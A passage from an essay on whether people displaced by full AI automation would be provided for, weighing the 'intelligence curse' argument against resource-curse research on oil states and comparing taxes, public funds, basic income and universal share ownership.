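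Trade with the owners might make a later break harder to survive. As long as the owners sold cheap tractors and medicines, local factories could not compete and would close, and young people would not learn the skills to run them. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls a related process anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop acquiring skills because they expect machines to take over the work. Everybody would benefit from the cheap goods while the trade lasted. But if the owners stopped wanting what they got in return, everyone else would have to rebuild industries that took generations to develop, without the people who knew how to run them.

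A community that wanted to be able to live without the owners of advanced AI would have to keep some of its own factories open, even though they were worse and more expensive to run and cheaper goods were available elsewhere. Countries accept similar costs today to produce their own food and weapons because they fear a blockade.

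## Whether people who are not needed would be provided for

People who lost their land and customers could still live well if somebody gave them an income. Parents, taxpayers and charities already support a large part of the world's population, including children, the very old and people too ill to work. The motive premise behind step (5) is that the owners would not support others once they gained nothing by it.

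### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can help remove a government that treats them badly. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears and the second weakens.

Schools show how the first reason works. Suppose a government spends 150,000 dollars on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by 600,000. If taxes take 30% of that, the government gets back 180,000, a profit of 30,000. Now suppose machines do most of the work that educated people used to do, and schooling raises earnings by only 100,000. The government gets back 30,000 and loses 120,000. It may still want to educate children, but it can no longer count this as an investment.

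Companies face the same calculation. Silicon Valley firms have given engineers free meals and even done their laundry, because an unhappy engineer could leave for a competitor. Drago and Laine expect companies and states to stop spending on people once it no longer brings a return, and they call this the intelligence curse. They accept that parents may still want human teachers, but they don't see who would have a reason to pay the teachers.

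Their first reason explains less of what governments do than they suggest. Rich countries spend roughly 8% of national income on public pensions, and pensioners' future tax payments are far too small to repay this. A government that cared only about revenue would have no reason to support people after they retired. Votes can explain pensions, so in a democracy the curse would take hold only if people lost their political power as well as their jobs.

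Drago and Laine partly agree. They think democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse, and they accept that incentives alone do not determine what a society will do. Their best case is a richer and more unequal version of Norway, where income from machines gives everybody a high standard of living. They still object to that world because it is static, with nobody able to rise by talent or work.

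### What oil income does to governments

The curse is named after the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be poorer and worse governed than one would expect. A rentier state, which lives on income from such resources, can pay its bills without its people's work, much as a government funded by AI could. Drago and Laine give the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where nearly three-quarters of the population lives on less than $2.15 a day despite about $24 trillion in untapped minerals. This is a poor example, because minerals still in the ground provide no income, and the country has also suffered terrible wars.

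In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He tested several explanations and found at least some support for each. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends their money. It can also buy support with public spending, or pay for more police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may not bring about the social changes that usually lead to democracy. On the tax explanation, Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury's objection that taxes in the Middle East have provoked revolts without producing demands for democracy.

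Two of these explanations imply that people do fairly well out of oil, at least for a while, because they pay little tax and the government spends money to keep them quiet. So evidence that oil prevents democracy shows that people can lose their say over oil money while still receiving some of it, but not that oil states neglect their people.

Even the link between oil and dictatorship is uncertain. Weak courts may deter most businesses other than oil companies, and may also help a dictator stay in power. Oil and dictatorship would then occur together even if neither caused the other. To address this, Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), tracked countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for resources to keep countries undemocratic.

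Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often when only countries producing at least 500 dollars' worth of oil per person were counted as oil producers.

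They also criticise Haber and Menaldo's conclusion that natural resources had helped democracy or made no difference to it in 45 of 53 countries that relied on them. Haber and Menaldo based this mostly on those countries having become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had moved further towards democracy, so resources may still have slowed the countries that relied on them.

This is a good reply, but the dispute continues. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) reports large differences between regions and substantial evidence against a political curse. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American countries with oil were on average more democratic than their neighbours. Some researchers reviewed in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* think oil money stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. If AI income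 did the same, a country's institutions at the time of automation would matter a great deal.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway fits that last idea well. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over 300,000 dollars for each inhabitant. But oil supplies only about 30% of the government's revenue, and most of the rest depends on Norwegians who work. Norway therefore shows that voters can control a very large resource income while the country still needs them, but not that they could control it if it were the only income.

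Drago and Laine suggest that one sign of the curse taking hold will be government revenues that look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Congo. This is a doubtful warning sign, since Norway already fits it and provides for its people better than almost any other country.

Dictatorships are a harder test. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each then had a single ruler for decades, and both received a little over 8,000 dollars of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. They fell from 263 to only 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money.

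Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of rebellion. Oman's rulers faced a serious insurgency in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. Eibl and Hertog expect oil rulers who face no such threat to pay off a small group of supporters and keep the rest of the money. The sultan did not need his people's taxes, but he provided for them well because he needed them not to join the rebels.

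Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a ruler with advanced AI, who could use surveillance to detect a rebellion early and drones to put it down, and could later withdraw any concessions. Their objection depends on premise (3). If that premise holds, Equatorial Guinea is a better guide than Oman to whether people would be provided for.

The smaller Gulf monarchies come closest to a world in which citizens' labour does not matter. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. Citizens get well-paid government jobs, help with housing, and free schooling and health care. The foreigners get wages, often low ones, and usually have to leave when they lose their right to work there. The economy could largely do without the citizens' labour, but they are treated better than the foreigners it depends on because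 only citizens have a recognised claim on the oil money.

This is better evidence against step (5) than Norway is. But the citizens are few, so supporting them costs little, and they staff the army and the ministries. Many belong to families whose support the rulers value. No oil state has had a population that was both useless to its rulers and unable to threaten them, so oil states provide no direct evidence of how such a population would fare.

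### Support for people who produce nothing for the market

Pensioners are the obvious example of people who live well without working, but they have almost every advantage in getting support. They can vote, their children pay taxes, workers who expect to retire support them, and they can say that they paid for the previous generation. People who had never worked, and whom the owners neither knew nor expected to join, would have none of these advantages.

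People with severe disabilities from birth are a better test. Many have never earned a wage or voted, and they are too few to swing an election. Rich countries still pay for their care, sometimes at great cost. But their families vote, and taxpayers are partly insuring themselves, since any parent might have a disabled child. An owner of robots needs public insurance less, although he might want it if he feared losing his fortune to a rival.

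Ties to family and friends would still protect some people. If 10,000 owners each cared about 100 relatives and friends, they would look after at most a million people. If each of those people passed on enough to support another 100, the money could reach 100 million people, which is only a little over 1% of humanity. The gifts would probably shrink at each step.

Foreign aid is the best evidence of what people give when votes, family ties and expected returns are mostly absent. Amodei credits the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad, with helping to save tens of millions of lives. Governments sometimes give aid for diplomatic reasons, but the people it keeps alive can do little for the donors in return. So some people will pay to keep strangers alive, but rich countries give only about 0.3% of national income in aid, much less than they spend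 on their own pensioners.

Aid can also stop suddenly. In 2025 the US government closed its main aid agency and cancelled most of the agency's programmes, although foreign aid had cost only about 1% of the federal budget. The people who relied on those programmes could not vote in American elections or sue for the money.

Unlike aid recipients and disabled people, people who lost their jobs to AI would be the majority, and nearly every voter would be one of them or related to one. As long as elections decided how the government spent its money, they could vote themselves an income more easily than any minority can now. The comparison with foreign aid would fit them if voters lost control of the government, and it already fits people in countries without an AI industry. For example, a Nigerian who loses his job to an American AI system can't vote in the United States, where the system is taxed.

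### What provision would cost

If AI made output much larger, supporting everyone would take a much smaller share of it. World output is roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, and giving 10,000 dollars a year to each of eight billion people would cost 80 trillion, or about 80% of it. If output grew by 14% a year, as in the AK economy, while prices and population stayed the same, the same payments would take about 22% of output after ten years.

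| World output | Years needed | Cost of the payments, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0 | 80% |
| 10 times today's | 18 | 8% |
| 100 times today's | 35 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 times today's | 53 | 0.08% |

Laine considers a more generous case, in which American billionaires spend 1% of their wealth on everyone else. He estimates their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow about 70,000-fold, before this 1% could give every person on Earth the equivalent of 500,000 dollars. The arithmetic is right if the billionaires now have about 6 trillion dollars. One percent of that is 60 billion, and giving eight billion people 500,000 dollars each would take 4,000 trillion, about 67,000 times as much.

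The time this would take depends on the growth rate. Laine has in mind an economy that doubles every few months, and if it doubled every six months, the money would be available in eight years. At 14% growth a year, it would take about 85 years, so someone born when the machines took over would need other support for most or all of their life. Payments could start sooner, though, because 500,000 dollars is far more than it takes to keep a person out of poverty, and 1% is a small share to give. Amodei says that he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

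At such low costs, no one would have to starve even if most owners were selfish. Suppose output is 100 times today's, and one owner in ten cares about strangers. If that owner receives a tenth of all income, she could cover the whole cost with 8% of her income. Generous owners might each wait for another to pay, but any one of them could afford the whole cost alone.

Providing for everyone else would take more from the owners than the table suggests, because people need land to live on and grow food. In Barnett's formula, where land has an exponent of 0.05, owners who left half of all land to everyone else would produce 0.5^0.05, or about 97%, of what they could produce with all of it. The loss would stay at about 3% however rich they became. If land became the main limit on production, as Trammell and Patel expect it eventually would, giving up half of it could reduce the owners' output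 by nearly half. Owners might then be much less willing to give up land, even if they had been generous with food and medicine.

If providing for people costs little, owners are less likely to neglect them, but the low cost does not give anyone a right to support. People who lived on an owner's charity, as retainers once lived on a lord's, would have to hope that she and her heirs stayed generous.

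### Taxes on capital, consumption and land

While people still have votes and useful jobs, they could try to secure a legal claim to part of what the machines produce. Trammell and Patel think full automation should make redistribution easier in two ways, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their income to encourage hard work. Voters may also be more willing to tax income from inherited wealth, because they tend to see it as less deserved than wages.

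The simplest method is a progressive tax on capital. Amodei proposed a progressive tax in 2026, either on the rich or on AI companies. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This warning should persuade them only while they have reason to fear the mob, which is a good reason to pass the tax early.

The main difficulty with taxing capital is that it can move. A mine cannot leave the country, but its owner can build the next one abroad. Suppose the owners in the AK economy have 50 units of capital in each of two countries. If one country raises its tax and the owners put all their new investment in the other, after two years wear will have reduced the capital in the high-tax country to 40.5 units, while the other will have 89.5. Trammell and Patel add that a tax haven today stays small because it has few workers, but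 a haven full of robots could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. They conclude that a tax on capital needs an agreement between countries, which full automation would make more necessary and harder to reach.

A tax on capital can also slow growth by discouraging saving. A flat tax on consumption would avoid this. If half of the 6 units the owners spend in the AK economy's first year went to tax, everyone else would get 3 units and growth would stay at 14%. But an owner who prefers to accumulate machines instead of spending would pay very little. Trammell and Patel also point out that if owners expect a future government to lower the tax, they can put off their spending until it does, and keep control of the machines in the meantime.

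Trammell and Patel like the idea of taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps by giving every baby some capital. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had kept in case they lived longer, so taxing it should discourage saving less. The tax would raise little from owners who lived for centuries.

Land avoids the problem of flight, since nobody can move it abroad and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But a land tax cannot raise more than the land earns. About 5% of world income goes to natural resources, which is 625 dollars a year per person. That would not support many people today. If output grew tenfold and the share stayed the same, it would be 6,250 dollars. The share would also rise if machines began to crowd people out, so a land tax would raise the most money when people needed it most. Even so, most countries would have to agree to share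 the money, because land is very unevenly distributed between them.

### Public ownership, basic income and shares for everyone

A government that owned shares in AI companies would receive part of their profits without having to tax them. It would receive this money even if the companies built their data centres abroad, so capital flight would matter less. Reich's 2026 proposal for a public fund holding half of all AI shares would work this way.

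Acquiring the shares would be expensive unless the government took them without paying. Amodei imagines AI and chip companies with revenues of about 3 trillion dollars a year and a combined value of about 30 trillion. Half of the shares would then cost about 15 trillion dollars, or about six months of US output. If a third of revenue were profit, half of the profit would give each American about 1,500 dollars a year. The dividend would be enough to live on only if these companies became a much larger part of the economy, and by then their shares would cost far more. A government that wanted a large stake would therefore do better to buy early.

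The history of oil also suggests that public ownership carries risks. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to obstruct democracy when governments took the profits away from foreign companies. A state that owned the AI industry would no longer need its people's taxes, which is the condition that Drago and Laine fear. Norway's example suggests that a strong democracy can own a large fund safely, but giving such a fund to a government that voters already find hard to remove would be risky.

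A basic income, an equal payment to everyone, needs a tax or a fund to pay for it. In Saint-Paul's model, some owners favour a basic income because it gives them customers, but they would lose that reason if machines made everything they wanted. Drago and Laine doubt that governments with large debts could afford a generous payment before robots had greatly increased output, and they expect governments to restrict it to their own citizens.

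The size of the payments may also affect whether people fight over the wealth that isn't shared. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevented conflict better than payments to local governments.

A claim to regular payments can be weak even when the payments are popular. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend is very popular, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans could at least vote against him afterwards. Employees would have even less security under Amodei's suggestion that companies might keep paying them after they no longer add anything of value, unless their contracts guaranteed the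 payments. The suggestion also would not help people whom AI companies never employed.

Shares in a person's own name are harder to take away, because a government has to confiscate property rather than pass a smaller budget. They could also give people some control over the machines. According to Trammell and Patel, 42% of Americans own no shares. A US tax law passed in 2025 provides investment accounts for children, with contributions allowed from July 2026, and deposits 1,000 dollars for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The deposits will cost about 14 billion dollars, or roughly 0.02% of the value of US shares. If a child's deposit and the economy both grew by 14% a year, the deposit would be worth about 10,600 dollars after 18 years, but it would be no larger a share of the economy than when the child was born.

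People can also sell their shares. In the early 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for very little, and a few buyers ended up with much of Russian industry. Under full automation, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel mention a legal limit on how fast people may spend their capital. Such a limit would protect them from poverty, though it would also make the shares more like a pension than like property.

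Small investors may also never get the best shares. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and mostly large investors can buy into them. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money, or taxing private firms more heavily so that more of them sell shares to the public. If the founders kept most of the votes, ordinary shareholders would receive dividends but could not stop the machines, so they would not gain the leverage that workers lost.

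People could win all these claims more easily now than after they had lost their economic leverage, but paying for them would be much cheaper later, when output was larger. A law passed now could get both advantages by taxing owners only if labour's share of income fell below, say, 30%. Owners who don't believe in full automation would have little reason to oppose it, since they would expect never to pay. But the people it was meant to protect would still need enough power to stop the owners from repealing it when the tax fell due.
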